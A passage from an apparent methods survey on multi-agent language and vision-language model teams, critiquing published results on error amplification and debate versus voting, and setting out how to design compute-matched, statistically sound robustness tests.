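*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets a limit on how far such accumulation can raise the failure rate. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a task, each fails independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result. Then

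A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n

With three agents, the ratio is 2.4 at *p* = 0.2 and can never exceed 3. Kim and colleagues' standard teams had three or four agents, so 17.2 is far above the limit for task failures. If the three agents all do the same task and vote, the ratio falls to 0.104 / 0.2, or 0.52. A team of independent agents can therefore be more or less reliable than a single agent, depending on how the team combines the results.

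Other measurements in the Google study suggest a milder effect. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams with an orchestrator or peer discussion made 22.7% fewer on average. In a statistical model of performance, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). That test is weak because Kim and colleagues assigned each type of team one amplification value for all tasks, which makes the effect of amplification hard to separate from other differences between the types.

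The study set out to match compute by giving every arrangement the same number of reasoning tokens, but its efficiency figures do not fit this. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same success rate, yet the paper reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams. If both had used the same number of tokens, these figures would be almost equal.

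The success rates are more useful than the amplification factors. Centralized teams improved on single agents by 81% in financial analysis, where the work divides easily into parts. All four kinds of team did worse than single agents in the planning game, by 39% to 70%, because each step depends on the one before. None of these tasks included a deliberate disturbance, so the results show when teams are more accurate but don't measure their robustness.

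### Debate and voting on images

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with voting on questions that include images. It tested five VLMs on about 500 questions from each of six sets, which cover general recognition, mathematics, pathology and visual puzzles. All five models are far behind the best of late 2026. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One direct answer | Vote of five | Ordinary debate | Debate with varied methods |
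|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 44.2% | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19.0% | 16.8% | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

Ordinary debate used three agents and two rounds. In the last column, three agents each used a different reasoning method. For three of the models, another version, in which two agents argued opposing sides, did worse than a single direct answer.

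Ordinary debate beat the vote by 3.8 points on average, but the pathology questions account for just over half of this lead, and without them it falls to about two points. On those questions, asking a model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy, from 45.4% to 26.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the five votes came from separate chains of reasoning. A vote among five direct answers would be a fairer baseline there because it would separate the effect of communication from the effect of the prompt.

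Li and colleagues cite one especially large improvement, from 40.2% to 54.2%, when InternVL3-14B debated the visual puzzles. The 54.2% may be a misprint for 45.2%, because the model's reported average over the six sets is correct only with the lower score.

Li and colleagues found that debate used far more tokens and time than a single answer, but they did not give the voters the same budget, so their comparison of debate with voting is not matched for compute. The number of tokens a debate uses also depends on what agents send one another. On questions from GQA, Fan and colleagues measured 6,615 tokens per question when agents exchanged only text. Adding cropped image regions raised accuracy and reduced token use to 6,060 per question. A matched baseline would use the same number of tokens to generate additional independent answers.

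Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes. Nobody had disturbed the inputs, so these were the models' own errors. The category does not show that messages caused them, because three copies of one model could make the same mistake without influencing one another, and the debate record would look much the same.

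### Designing a fair test

A sound test would change one thing at a time. For a team of VLMs that answer questions about a photo, it could compare four arrangements of the same model:

| Arrangement | What it adds to the previous one |
|---|---|
| One agent answers once | – |
| Several agents answer separately and vote | Voting |
| Each agent also reconsiders alone, then they vote | More computation |
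| The agents read one another's answers, then vote | Communication |

The agents in the third arrangement should reconsider until they have used as many tokens as the communicating team. Token counts should include the image, which every agent must process again each turn.

Each arrangement needs a clean run as well as a disturbed one. Let *T* be the accuracy of the communicating team and *S* that of the agents that reconsider separately. The effect of communication on robustness is

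(T_disturbed − S_disturbed) − (T_clean − S_clean)

Suppose a disturbance lowers the team's accuracy from 84% to 70%, and that of the separate agents from 80% to 66%. Both drops are 14 points, so the difference between them is zero. Communication made the team four points more accurate in both conditions, but no more robust. If we reported only the disturbed scores, communication would wrongly appear to improve robustness.

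In a fair comparison, each separate agent should receive the same disturbance as its counterpart in the team. If the second of three agents in the team receives a blurred photo, the second separate agent should receive the same blurred photo. Many published baselines don't allow this comparison. In the SafeCoop experiment, the cars that drove alone received no false messages. *AgentPerturb* disturbed the inputs of single agents but did not test teams on the same tasks.

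Mixed teams should be compared with their strongest member as well as their average one. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, debates between different models scored between the best and worst single-model teams. On three sets of image questions, ordinary debate averaged 61.9% with mixed models and 62.6% with the best single-model team. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model. Replacing a weak model with a strong one can easily look like a benefit of teamwork, as it did in the eye-disease study. Better tools can too, so every arrangement should have the same ones.

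Finally, the test needs enough questions and repeated runs. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 500 questions and 9 points with 100. Li and colleagues report that more agents generally help, but on MathVista accuracy was 66.6% with two agents, 66.4% with five and 70.2% with six, and these differences could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of two sets, so their individual results have margins of error of around 20 points.

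Comparing the arrangements question by question makes better use of the same data. Suppose two arrangements give different results on 40 of 500 questions, with the team right on 28 and the separate agents right on the other 12. The team's accuracy is only 3.2 points higher, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Repeating both arrangements with new random seeds would then show whether the advantage persists.
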